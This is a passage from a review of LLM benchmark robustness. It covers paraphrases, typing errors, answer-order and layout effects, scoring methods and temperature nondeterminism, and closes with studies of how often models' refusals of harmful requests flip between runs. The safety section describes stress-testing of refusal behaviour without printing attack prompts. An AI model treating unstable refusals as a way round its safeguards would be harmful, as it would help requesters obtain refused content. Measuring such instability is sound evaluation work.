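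*On Robustness and Reliability* covers more models and milder changes. GPT-4o mini wrote five paraphrases for each of about 53,000 questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks, and 34 models answered them. The answer options kept their wording and order. The paper then compared scores across 1,000 random versions of each benchmark, which used either the original wording or one of the five paraphrases for each question. On MMLU, 28 models scored higher on the original wording than on the typical random version, five scored about the same and one scored lower, though the models' ranking barely changed.

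The paper calls the decline significant but gives no average for it. Its figures suggest a loss of around 5 points, from a mean accuracy of about 0.59 on the original wording to 0.54 on both the first and the fifth paraphrase. This estimate is rough because the two averages may not cover exactly the same questions. The count of 28 models doesn't show how large the decline is. Random versions of a test with thousands of questions all score nearly the same, so even a tiny loss puts the original wording above them.

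Individual answers changed more than the averages. For 15% to 30% of questions, depending on the benchmark, the models on average gave at least two different answers across the six wordings. The number of different answers rose steadily with each added paraphrase. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* treats this rise as evidence that the paraphrases were good, but faulty paraphrases would produce the same rise, and manual checks were planned but not yet done.

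### What typing errors do to scores

*LANTERN* shows most clearly how accuracy falls as questions are perturbed more heavily. It covers 12 open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They averaged 59.4% on unperturbed MMLU questions, and the table shows how many points they lost on average when the questions were perturbed.

| Type of error | 10% of words | 30% of words | 50% of words |
|---|---|---|---|
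| Altered letters | 1.6 | 3.9 | 6.1 |
| A missing letter | 1.3 | 3.2 | 5.4 |
| A doubled letter | 0.8 | 1.7 | 2.7 |

The type of error matters as well as the amount. Doubled letters lower scores less than half as much as altered ones, perhaps because all the original letters are still there. At the error rate closest to ordinary typing, the average loss is below 2 points for all three types. Kodavali and Singh generated the damaged questions with three random seeds, and MMLU scores varied with a standard deviation of about 0.5 to 1 point, so the smallest losses in the table for a single model are hard to distinguish from chance. The largest loss was 10.6 points, for Phi-3.5-mini when half the words had altered letters. At a similarly high error rate, models tested by Romanou and colleagues lost between 4 and 9 points.

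On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, Kodavali and Singh found no trend. Their models averaged 30.4% on clean questions and 29.7% with altered letters in half the words. They suggest that the difficulty of the questions outweighs the effect of the typing errors. A simpler explanation is that most of the models scored barely above the 25% expected from guessing, so their scores had almost no room to fall.

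In *LANTERN*, Gemma-2-2B scored 7.35% on clean questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder test with up to ten options per question, and 22.17% when one word in ten had altered letters. The clean score is lower than guessing would give, so something probably went wrong in the clean run, such as a scoring rule that missed the model's answers, though Kodavali and Singh count the result as robustness. Raising the share of words with errors to half lowered the score to 20.75%, much as it lowered the other models' scores.

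Joshi reports a more reassuring result from health care, where performance was stable or better in 151 of 270 cases. "Stable" means the model lost less than 5% of its original score. The study tested a GPT model, a Llama model and BlueBERT, a smaller medical language model. The tasks were to identify the sentiment of tweets, sort medical abstracts by condition and answer questions about clinical notes.

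Besides typing errors, the 270 cases include homophones, such as "decease" for "disease", and deleted words, which can remove information that the task needs. The total also counts each condition three or four times, once for every scoring measure. A separate breakdown counts each condition once, with 24 conditions for each type of change. Typing errors left performance stable or better in 15 of the 24 and never lowered a model's score by more than half. Deleted words left performance stable in only 8 and lowered the score by more than half in four.

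Joshi's results and those in *LANTERN* are more similar than they look. The average loss in *LANTERN*, 1.6 points from 59.4%, is a relative loss of 2.7%, which Joshi would call stable. When 30% of words are perturbed, the relative loss is 6.6%, which Joshi would call a decrease.

Typing errors sometimes improved performance in the health study. In one case, the text described gallbladder cancer, and the answer key was "Digestive System Disease". The model first chose "Neoplasm", the category for tumours, but switched to the answer in the key when errors damaged words such as "carcinoma" and "cancer". Joshi concludes that an error can help by hiding a distracting detail. However, gallbladder cancer belongs in both categories, so the original answer was reasonable, and the model matched the key only after losing relevant information.

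Neither study provides much evidence about longer answers. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* found that typing errors did the most damage in tasks that require reasoning or generated text, and that adding more worked examples to the prompt did not help. In coding tests by Romanou and colleagues, models copied broken words from the prompt into their programs, which then failed to run.

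### Why paraphrasing has both large and negligible effects

Results vary widely, and those of *On Robustness and Reliability* fall in the middle. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) found that paraphrasing lowered the ARC scores of two models of about 7 billion parameters by between 6 and 10 points. In *Say It Another Way* (2025), no model lost more than 2.3 points on MMLU. In Brittlebench, GPT-4o's paraphrases lowered the scores of seven of the eight main models by about a point or less.

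Some of this spread comes from differences in how well the models scored before any rewording. Six of the nine models in *Say It Another Way* scored within about two points of guessing on the original MMLU questions, so no paraphrase could have lowered their accuracy much. The most accurate model, Gemma3-12B, lost the most. Comparing only models that start well above guessing would make the studies easier to reconcile, but other explanations remain.

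*RoParQ* (2025) partly tests whether the choice of paraphrase generator matters. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrased the same questions, and accuracy was similar on the originals and both sets of paraphrases. These two generators seem interchangeable, but paraphrases by weaker models or people might affect accuracy differently. Human rewordings collected by Jang and colleagues lowered accuracy considerably, although the systems they tested also had to search for documents, which may account for some of the drop.

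Results could also depend on which kind of rewording a generator favours. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) applied separate kinds of change to the same prompts. On text-completion tasks, syntactic changes raised the performance of Llama 3 8B by 15.9% and that of Command R+, a larger model, by 1.6%. Vocabulary changes lowered the performance of Llama 3 8B by 4.3% and raised that of Command R+ by 2.7%. A finding that synonyms hurt performance more than syntactic changes do may therefore not carry over to another model or task.

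There is less evidence on back-translation. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) compared it with synonym and structural changes on 106 questions, using a measure meant to detect signs of dishonesty inside the model. The measure was almost perfect on the original wording but only slightly better than chance after each of the three kinds of rewording. Because all three results were so close to chance, the test could hardly have shown a difference between them. The measure also does not assess whether answers are right.

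**Lost technical terms.** The evidence here is indirect. *Prompt Engineering* (2025) replaced nouns and verbs with synonyms and found that more specific nouns did more harm than replacement verbs, which fits the idea because technical terms are mostly nouns. *Evaluating Harmful Memorization in LLM Code Generation* (2025) used one model to write two new versions of each programming task. Accuracy fell far less on versions that kept the meaning than on versions that changed it, so a paraphrase set with many faulty items should produce a large loss. Kostić and colleagues leave the causes of their result to future work, but they could test this one with their existing data. Their generator listed its swaps, so they could compare questions that lost a technical term with questions that didn't.

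*Prompt Engineering* tested how the amount of rewording affects performance by replacing 33%, 67% or 100% of the chosen words with synonyms. Performance generally fell as the share rose. *Same Task, Different Statement* (2026) suggests that free paraphrasing is a fairly small change. It counted a problem as solved if a model succeeded on any available version. The solve rate was 60.3% for the original plus five free paraphrases and 76.0% for the original plus a set of planned reformulations. The two sets may have contained different numbers of versions, which would explain part of the gap. Neither result shows how much of the disagreement between published paraphrase studies comes from the amount of rewording, because those studies don't measure it on a common scale.

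**Model-written text may be easier for models.** Romanou and colleagues suggest this as one reason their paraphrases did so little harm. A model that paraphrases a question may replace unusual phrasing with standard phrasing, and models may also do better on text that models wrote. Either effect could offset the harm from the new wording. Romanou and colleagues did not test the idea, and they note that models may instead be robust to paraphrasing.

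*Voice Under Revision* (2026) had three recent models rewrite personal narratives and measured the change in perplexity, which is how unpredictable a text is to a language model. Perplexity fell by 22.6% in GPT-5.4's rewrites, 9.4% in Claude Sonnet's and 4.5% in Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Models therefore seem to make text more predictable when they reword it, but benchmark questions may change less because they are already tidier than personal narratives.

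It is less clear that predictable text is easier to answer. *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level* (2025) studied systems that look up documents before answering, and found that the losses in performance were not explained by how natural a reworded query was to the model. The synonym study also gives little sign that a model benefits from its own wording. Llama-3.3-70B wrote the synonym variants but lost 9.3 points on MMLU, about the same as GPT-5-mini (9.3) and Mistral Large (9.4), which started with almost the same score.

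To test the explanation properly, a researcher could have people and models paraphrase the same questions, check that both sets keep the technical terms, and match the sets on how much of the text changed. If models still scored higher on the model-written set, and the gap was largest where paraphrasing had lowered perplexity most, the explanation would have good support.

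## Answer order, layout and how answers are read

Testers can perturb a question without rewording it or adding typing errors, by reordering the answer options, relabeling them or changing the punctuation around them. Published effects of these changes range from about 1 to 76 accuracy points. Some of this variation comes from how models behave, and some from scoring rules that fail to identify an answer when its letter or format changes.

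| Change | Example | What the tester has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Option shuffling | Mercury moves from B to D | The key moves too, and no option says "both A and B" |
| Label replacement | A, B, C, D become 1, 2, 3, 4, or four identical dashes | The scoring rule accepts the new labels |
| Reordered examples or premises | Two worked examples, or two supporting documents, swap places | No example or document depends on an earlier one |
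| Separators and spacing | "A. Venus" becomes "A) Venus", or a semicolon replaces a line break | The scoring rule still finds the answer |

### Preferences for a position or a label

The last option in a four-option question is usually D, so a model that picks it too often might favour either the letter or the position. *PageRecall* (2026) describes this problem in a system that answers questions from research papers. To fix it, the system asked each question three times, with the option texts in their original order, reversed and rotated, and took a majority vote. On a 50-question test, the vote corrected four answers and changed no others, raising accuracy from 84% to 92%. But voting counters both preferences, so it doesn't show which one the system had.

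Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, tried to separate the effect of an option's letter from the effect of its position in 20 models. In one test they shuffled the letters, so that a list might run B, D, A, C from top to bottom. In another they removed the letters and took the text of an option as the answer. To measure the bias, they computed accuracy separately for questions whose right answer was A, B, C or D, and took the standard deviation of the four figures, which is zero if the model does equally well wherever the right answer is. For GPT-3.5-turbo on MMLU, the standard deviation was 5.5 points with normal letters, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 with no letters. Zheng and colleagues concluded that the letters caused most of the bias and that position had a smaller, irregular effect.

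*When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) found the shuffled-letter test inconclusive because its effect on bias varied so widely between models. Replacing the letters with rare symbols that have no natural order was also inconclusive. The models still favoured some symbols over others, and shuffling the symbols changed the bias unpredictably. In the test without letters, the model no longer answers with a letter, so the scoring changes along with the labels, and either change could reduce the bias.

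To separate a preference for certain letters from a preference for certain positions, a tester can place the right answer in every position under every letter, which makes 16 combinations for four options, and then compare average accuracy by letter with average accuracy by position. Some of the lists will have their letters out of order, which may look odd. GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy fell from 67.2% to 63.9% when Zheng and colleagues shuffled the option letters.

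Even this design would miss the effect of how the unlikely options are arranged, which *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) found in questions with 20 options. For each question, it separated three leading candidates from the remaining options, which the model gave almost no probability when judging options one at a time. Shuffling all 20 options changed 17.8% of the answers of Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Shuffling only the candidates among their own positions changed 14.0%, and shuffling only the unlikely options changed 15.3%. In that last test, every candidate kept its letter and position, so a preference for particular letters or positions can't explain the changes.

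Worked examples in the prompt can also create a preference for one answer position. In *ABCD*, Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026) built 1,000 multiple-choice questions out of random words and chose a "correct" option for each at random, so a model should score about 25%. When they put the correct option in the same position in all the test questions and the five worked examples, some models scored above 95%. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models referred directly to the earlier answers in their reasoning.

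Nowak and colleagues then replaced the letters with identical dashes, asked for the full text of the chosen option and matched it to the list by meaning. Several models dropped to around 25% on the nonsense questions, though others stayed near 50%. On real benchmarks, the method cut the variance across answer positions by about two-thirds in 13 open models, and average accuracy fell only slightly. The method changes the labels, the form of the answer and the scoring together, so the drop in variance can't be attributed to the dashes alone.

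### Order effects in newer models

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, ran MMLU four times for each model and prompt style. The right answer was always at A in one run, B in the next, then C, then D. The table shows the gap in percentage points between the best and worst of the four runs. "Reasoning" means that the prompt asked the model to think step by step before answering.

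| Model | Direct answer | Direct, five examples | Reasoning | Reasoning, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models have smaller gaps. The smallest model clearly has a larger gap than the rest, but the gap soon stops shrinking with size. Qwen3-32B has an average gap of 3.8 points across the four prompt styles, lower than GPT-5.2 (4.4), DeepSeek-V4 (4.6) and Qwen3-235B (6.6). Among the larger models, prompt style seems to matter more than size. When the prompt had no examples, asking for reasoning shrank the gap in six of the eight models tested.

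English results also poorly predict results in other languages. With the reasoning prompt, GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 points in Chinese, and Qwen3-32B had a gap of 29.5 points in Arabic. Li and colleagues describe models that produce long reasoning before they answer as nearly immune, but they tested this only on two DeepSeek models, one of which had little gap to begin with.

The same study placed the document that contained the answer at different positions among 20 documents. In English, the gap between a model's best and worst positions ranged from 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 to 6.8 for Qwen3-1.7B, and most models did better when the document came first or last than when it was in the middle. In *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) review earlier research which found that changing only the order of worked examples could change accuracy by a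 large amount. The best order for one model often wasn't the best for another, and the effect shrank when the prompt held hundreds of examples.

A gap between positions measures only a net preference, so it misses changes that cancel out. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) shuffled the options of 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test and found no overall position bias in eight models. The correctness of the answer still changed between the two orders on 0.5% to 6.2% of questions for the leading models and on 25% to 30% for small ones, with gains about equal to losses. The study attributes these changes to randomness. Checking that requires rerunning the identical prompts, because a model can be sensitive to the order of the options without favouring any position.

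In *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical benchmarks, Grok 4's scores on one small benchmark varied a lot when the answer options were reordered. To check whether this was just variation between runs, the testers also ran the same order several times. Scores varied less across those runs than when the order changed.

The order of the options can affect a strong model's answer when the choice is hard. In *Tampered ML* (2026), models compared a piece of machine learning research with a copy that contained a planted flaw, and had to choose the sound one. They often chose correctly in one order and wrongly in the other. A judge model read the explanations for the correct choices in these split decisions, to test whether the models had simply picked the first option and been lucky. Claude Opus 4.6 had one of the most visible order effects. Yet its explanation identified the planted flaw in 92.0%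 of those cases, so it was able to find the flaw but still chose the flawed version when the order changed.

### Seven perturbation families on the same questions

Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, offer the most direct comparison of order and layout with rewording and typing errors. They tested models from four families (Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen) on three factual datasets and three that ask for opinions or values. The factual ones were MMLU, ARC and CulturalBench-Easy, which tests knowledge of cultures. The others were the Political Compass Test, ValueBench and the World Values Survey. The model always had to pick one labelled option, and the temperature was 0. For each item i, they computed

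Cᵢ = maxᵧ nᵢ(y) / Nᵢ

where nᵢ(y) is the number of variants on which the model gave answer y, and Nᵢ is the number of valid variants. If a model answers "agree" on seven of ten variants, its consistency on that item is 0.7. The table gives the averages.

| Perturbation | All datasets | Factual | Opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option order | 0.407 | 0.485 | 0.328 |
| Label replacement | 0.799 | 0.827 | 0.771 |
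| Format (separators, spacing, capitals) | 0.808 | 0.873 | 0.743 |
| Paraphrase | 0.913 | 0.938 | 0.888 |
| Spelling errors | 0.927 | 0.938 | 0.917 |
| Logically equivalent instructions | 0.935 | 0.943 | 0.928 |
| Synonyms | 0.936 | 0.938 | 0.933 |

Across all seven, consistency averaged 0.849 on factual questions and 0.787 on opinion questions. Kamal and colleagues conclude that option order is by far the largest source of instability, but whether that is right depends on what they counted as the same answer.

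Suppose a model chooses Mercury in four different orders of the planet question, where Mercury is B, then C, then A, then B again. Its consistency is 1 if the tester counts the options it chose, but 0.5 if the tester counts letters, because its most common letter, B, appears in only two of the four answers. Counting letters would also give a consistency of 1 to the model, described earlier, that always answers "B". The tester therefore has to map each letter back to the option it stood for before counting.

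Kamal and colleagues state that they did this for replaced labels, so that "1" and "A" count as the same answer. For shuffled options, they say only that they tracked "the correct answer when one exists", which doesn't cover opinion questions because they have no correct answer.

If answers are counted by content, a model's consistency on an item can't be lower than the share of the item's variants that it gets right, because the right answer is one of the answers counted. Average consistency is therefore at least as high as average accuracy, so a consistency of 0.485 on the shuffled factual questions would mean that the models got fewer than half of them right. But Hua and colleagues found that models of 7 to 9 billion parameters from the same four families scored between 83% and 90% on the harder part of ARC. If the models in Kamal's study also scored 83% on ARC, they could have averaged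 at most 31% on the other two datasets, barely above guessing.

Kamal and colleagues don't name the exact model versions, so unusually weak models could explain the result, but a count by letter more likely explains at least some of the data. The 0.407 should not be used to compare option order with other perturbations until someone recounts the stored answers by content, which would be quick. The statistics given for each dataset across all models also need rechecking, because they are identical to those for Gemma alone.

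The gap between factual and opinion questions depends less on option order. When option order is excluded, average consistency is 0.910 on factual questions and 0.863 on opinion questions, and the gap shrinks from 0.062 to 0.046. Nearly half of the remaining gap comes from format changes, where the gap is 0.130. Part of the gap may also come from the answer scales, because a move from "agree" to "strongly agree" lowers consistency as much as a move to "strongly disagree", although few people would call the first a change of opinion.

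The consistency score also depends on the number of variants per item. With two variants, it can't fall below 0.5, but with many variants of a four-option question, it can fall to 0.25. Perturbation families are only comparable on this measure if each has the same number of variants per item.

### Separators and spacing

The best-known figure on layout is the 76-point spread between the best and worst prompt formats that Sclar and colleagues reported in 2023 for LLaMA-2-13B. They wrote a small grammar of formats that varies the capitalization of a field such as "Passage: ", its separator, the spacing before the next field, and the way lists are numbered. They then used an algorithm to search for the best and worst formats without running every format on every item. The 76-point spread was an extreme case; with ten random formats for each of 53 tasks, the median was 7.5 points. For GPT-3.5,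 the median was 6.4 points and the maximum 56, over 320 formats. The spread can grow but never shrink as a tester adds formats, so spreads from studies with different numbers of formats are not comparable.

Newer models also show large spreads. Su and colleagues changed only the character that separates worked examples, trying 30 characters, including the line break. Accuracy on MMLU varied by 16.1 points for Llama-3.1-70B, 18.3 for Llama-3.1-8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29.4 for Gemma-2-9B. On the harder part of ARC, the same four models varied by 1.8 to 10.5 points, so the effect depends heavily on the benchmark. GPT-4o's accuracy on MMLU ranged from 33.0% with "?" between the examples to 78.6% with "@". Naming the separator in the prompt raised average accuracy in all three models they tried this on.

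Small models have remained sensitive to the prompt template even after training on varied prompts. *Prompt-Robust Language Models* (Sadrieh and Štefánik, 2026) compared several training methods on four models of up to 8 billion parameters. Under every method, the best and worst templates still differed by 40% to 57% of performance. The templates differ in wording as well as structure, and the main score measures how much of the expected text the output reproduces.

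### The case that scoring creates the sensitivity

A program can read a multiple-choice answer in several ways. With log-likelihood scoring, it picks the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as the next piece of text, without having the model write anything. With rigid matching, the model writes a response and the program searches it for a pattern such as "Answer: B". A judge model instead marks the written response by its meaning.

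The first two methods can fail when the layout changes. One of the 12 multiple-choice templates that Hua and colleagues used specifies the reply format "I have chosen option [choice]". A model that follows this instruction will begin with "I", so A, B, C and D are all unlikely as the first token. If a program compares their probabilities at that position, the ranking may have little to do with the answer the model would have given.

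Hua and colleagues ran seven models on six benchmarks, half of them multiple-choice, and scored the results with these traditional methods and with a judge. Under log-likelihood scoring, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy on ARC ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points, compared with 0.5 points under the judge. (The paper also gives the range under the judge as 17 points, which is impossible for 12 scores with that standard deviation. It may be a misprint for 1.7.) On the MATH benchmark, where the traditional scoring rule accepts equivalent expressions, the rule and the judge gave similarly stable results, so a rigid rule can work if it is carefully written.

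Three students also marked answers by hand for a sample of 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. The table shows their results for Gemma-2-9B and the average rank correlation between templates for the four open models.

| Benchmark | Rank correlation, log-likelihood | Rank correlation, judge | Questions with the same human mark on all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
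| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |

Using the judge improves the results on every benchmark. The students and the judge agree closely on these three, so a lenient judge is unlikely to explain the improvement. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) provides similar evidence. Rigid matching ranked Gemma-3-27B above Qwen-3-32B on MMLU, but a judge and human markers both ranked it below.

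Some older evidence on layout now looks doubtful. Hua and colleagues retested Llama-2-7B-Chat and found that the standard deviation across templates fell from 14.1 points to 1.8 when a judge scored the answers. Sclar and colleagues mainly scored by ranking probabilities, so much of their 76-point difference may come from the scoring method, although they used a different Llama 2 model and different tasks. Su and colleagues used log-likelihood scoring for the open models. For GPT-4o, they had to write their own matching rule after the standard one failed to parse the responses. If a question mark between the examples led GPT-4o to answer in an unexpected form, the rule could have marked right answers as wrong.

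### What the scoring argument leaves unexplained

When Hua and colleagues had people mark GPQA answers generated without random sampling, the mark changed at least once across the templates on 48% of the questions. They conclude from their human marks that templates have minimal impact on correctness, but that is hard to accept for GPQA. Using a judge made the average scores more stable, but many individual answers still changed between right and wrong.

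The argument also applies much better to layout than to order, because none of the 12 templates moves an answer option. In the tests by Li and colleagues, the models wrote out their answers, and the layout, labels and matching rule stayed the same while the right answer moved from A to D. A rule that misses some response formats should miss about as many responses in each position, unless the position also affects how the model phrases its answer. Rigid matching alone is therefore a poor explanation for a 20.8-point gap.

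Bogavelli, Bamgbose and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models in Enterprise Applications*, provide evidence from longer generated answers. They gave 11 models office tasks such as summarising support cases, and changed the prompts by, for example, moving the instructions or reordering a list. A judge first decided whether the two responses differed in content. If they did, the judge rated the quality of both, except in a task of filling in set fields, where a program compared the entries with the key. The score is

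robustness = 1 − (share of responses whose content changed) × (share of those whose quality also changed)

The product is the share of all responses that changed in both content and quality. Changes of position scored 76.3 out of 100, so about 24% of responses changed in both. Small edits to wording, spelling and punctuation scored 85.5. The paper calls translation the hardest category, but its average scores for translated prompts, 79.2 and 82.1, are higher than the average for position. Each model also answered identical prompts twice, and scores on those pairs were uniformly high, so neither sampling nor an erratic judge explains most of the effect. The score counts improvements as failures, so it shows that responses depend on the order of the prompt, but not that reordering makes them worse.

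A change of format can also be a real failure. If a company's software expects a single letter and the model writes "Mercury", the software breaks even though the answer is right. Someone testing such a product should use the product's own rule for reading answers, but that rule would understate what the model knows.

A tester can separate the two explanations by scoring the same responses in several ways. The model writes a full response to every variant, and responds to the canonical prompt several times to provide a run-to-run baseline. The tester marks all the responses with the rigid rule and with a judge, and gives a sample to people who can't see which variant each response came from. Suppose a new layout changes the rigid rule's mark on 20 of 100 questions and the human mark on 6, while rerunning the same prompt changes the human mark on 5. Nearly all of the apparent sensitivity then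 comes from the scoring. If the new layout changes the human mark on 18 instead, the model's answers do depend on the layout.

The tester has to make this comparison question by question, not on averages. Log-likelihood scores don't come from a written response, so they need an extra step. For each variant, the tester can compare the option with the highest probability to the option the model gives when it writes freely. If only the first changes with the layout, the scoring method is causing the change.

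## Temperature, seeds and run-to-run variation

Repeated sampling is both a perturbation family and the baseline for the others. The variation in a model's answers to the same prompt depends partly on the sampling settings and partly on the computers that run the model.

### What temperature and seeds control

A model gives every possible next token a score. Software turns the scores z into probabilities using the temperature T, then draws a token at random:

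pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σ exp(zⱼ / T)

If the only two candidate tokens score 2 and 1, the first has a 73% chance of being chosen at temperature 1, 88% at 0.5 and 97% at 0.3. At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the highest-scoring token, which researchers call greedy decoding. The output should then be the same every time, "at least theoretically", according to *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025).

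The random draws come from a number generator that starts from a seed. The seed controls only these draws, and the same seed gives the same sequence. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that fixing the seed can't remove variation in the scores themselves, which is the kind that remains at temperature 0.

### Why answers differ at temperature 0

Computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum can change its result. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests in a batch, and the batch size affects the order in which the server adds numbers. The scores for one person's prompt therefore depend slightly on how busy the server is.

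Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) demonstrates this with Qwen3-235B. The prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman", sent 1,000 times at temperature 0, produced 80 different responses. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". With software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. That software is slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 for the same work in a separate test on a smaller model.

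Such small shifts in the scores change the output only when the top two tokens are nearly tied, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured token probabilities across several processors and batch sizes, and found that probabilities near 0 or 1 hardly changed, while those between 0.2 and 0.8 varied significantly. A model is therefore more likely to switch between refusing and answering when the two are about equally probable, and a long response has more places where runs can diverge.

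Testers who run their own models can measure run-to-run variation directly. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) repeats greedy decoding under 12 hardware and software configurations and calculates the standard deviation of accuracy across them.

### Which models accept a temperature setting

Many published robustness tests use temperature 0, but several current models don't allow it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave temperature out, and some values return an error. For the earlier Claude Fable 5, AWS's *Claude Fable 5* page says temperature must be 1.0 or unset. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* says the sampling settings were removed on Claude Sonnet 5. When testing through a gateway like OpenRouter, it's worth checking whether the gateway rejects a temperature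 setting or silently drops it.

A user's table in the OpenAI developer forum thread *Request for Compatibility Matrix* shows that OpenAI's reasoning models generally don't accept sampling settings. GPT-5.2 accepts a temperature when its reasoning effort is set to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra also offers that setting, so it may accept a temperature too, but a tester would have to try it. GPT-6.1 Sol doesn't offer it. People who run open-weight models on their own hardware can choose any sampling settings.

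If testers can't change a model's temperature, they have to measure the baseline run-to-run variation at the default settings, where it will probably be higher than at temperature 0.

### Measuring the baseline

Suppose a model refuses a request 80% of the time, and a typing error has no effect on that. A tester who runs each version once will see different labels with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%, and could easily report that typing errors flip a third of such requests. This procedure avoids the mistake:

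1. Fix the model version, sampling settings, response length and scoring rule at the values the perturbation test will use.
2. Run the canonical prompt at least twice on every item, and do the same for each variant. Mix the runs in random order over the same period, so that server load and silent updates affect both alike.
3. Label all the responses with the same judge, then send some of them through the judge a second time. Any label that changes on an identical response is judge noise.
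4. For each item, find the share of canonical–canonical pairs with different labels (D₁), the same share for variant–variant pairs (D₂), and the share for canonical–variant pairs (D₁₂).
5. Average the excess over items, and resample the items to get an interval:

excess = D₁₂ − (D₁ + D₂) / 2

In the example, all three shares are 0.32 on average and the excess is 0. If the typing error had lowered the refusal rate to 50%, D₁ would still be 0.32, D₁₂ and D₂ would both be 0.50, and the excess would be 0.09. Two runs per item are enough to estimate the average over several hundred items, but far too few to tell which items are unstable.

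An any-failure rate needs a different comparison because it rises with the number of tries even if the variants have no effect. Five variants run once each should be compared with five runs of the canonical prompt. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) matched the number of tries in this way.

### How often refusals flip

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026; first released December 2025, revised October 2026) applied repeated sampling to safety. Four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters responded to 876 harmful requests from two public collections, AdvBench and HarmBench. Each model responded to every request 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1). A judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each response as refusing, partly complying or complying. Larsen's stability index, SSI,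 works like the consistency score of Kamal and colleagues. It is the share of a prompt's responses that have the most common label. For a prompt p with N = 20 responses, SSI(p) = max꜀ n꜀ / N, where n꜀ is the number of responses with label c.

A prompt with 17 refusals and 3 partial responses scores 0.85. It also counts toward Larsen's flip rate, which the table gives as the percentage of prompts that received more than one label.

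| Model | Five runs at temperature 0 | Five runs at temperature 1 | All 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9 | 12.6 | 18.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1 | 23.6 | 27.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2 | 22.8 | 26.3 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0 | 18.4 | 27.7 |

The headline range of 18% to 28% comes from the last column, which combines 20 runs per prompt across four temperatures and so gives each prompt more chances to flip. The other columns are more relevant to a developer who runs a model at one temperature. The average stability index was high, between 0.938 and 0.965, so most of the prompts that flipped had a clear majority label.

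Larsen also checked how often a single run matches the majority label. For Llama 3.1 8B, judged by Llama 3.1 70B, one run matched the majority label of all 20 runs for 92.5% of prompts. Within a single temperature, one run matched the majority of five runs for 98.7% of prompts at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. Larsen calls the majority label "ground truth", but it is only the judge's most common label, so the 92.5% measures consistency, not accuracy. The figure is also slightly inflated, because the single run is itself counted in the majority.

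The flips are concentrated in copyright requests. Larsen sorted the prompts by keyword and found that 89.3% of the 112 copyright requests were unstable, with an index below 0.8. That is about 100 prompts, and Llama 3.1 8B had only about 125 unstable prompts in total. (The hacking and misinformation figures would add about 32 more, exceeding that total, so either the categories overlap or the figures come from different sets of labels.) None of the 15 self-harm prompts was unstable. Much of the instability therefore seems to be about whether to reproduce protected text, rather than whether to explain something dangerous, such as how to build a weapon.

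### How prompts can flip while the average stays put

*SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. The benchmark has 440 unsafe instructions, and a judge marks each response as fulfilling or refusing the request. Across three runs of each of 26 open models at temperature 0.7, the share of requests a model fulfilled varied negligibly. The models are old now, but the arithmetic applies to any model.

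Many individual responses can change between runs while the overall fulfilment rate barely moves. Suppose a model always refuses 264 of 440 requests, always fulfils 88, and fulfils each of the other 88 (the borderline requests) half of the time. On average it fulfils 30%. Over five runs, a borderline request gets the same label every time with probability 2 × (½)⁵ = 1/16, so about 82 of the 88 change label at least once, or 19% of the whole benchmark. But the number of borderline requests fulfilled per run has a standard deviation of only √(88 × ¼) ≈ 4.7, or 1.1 percentage points of the total, so the overall rate stays around 29% to 31%.

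More generally, if a share D of labels differs between two runs of an N-item test, and the items vary independently, then

standard deviation of the overall rate = √( D / 2N )

Here D is 10%, because two runs disagree on half of the 88 borderline requests. With 100 items instead of 440, the standard deviation would be 2.2 points. The formula holds only if items vary independently. If a provider updates the model between runs, many items can move the same way, and the rate will shift by more than the formula predicts.

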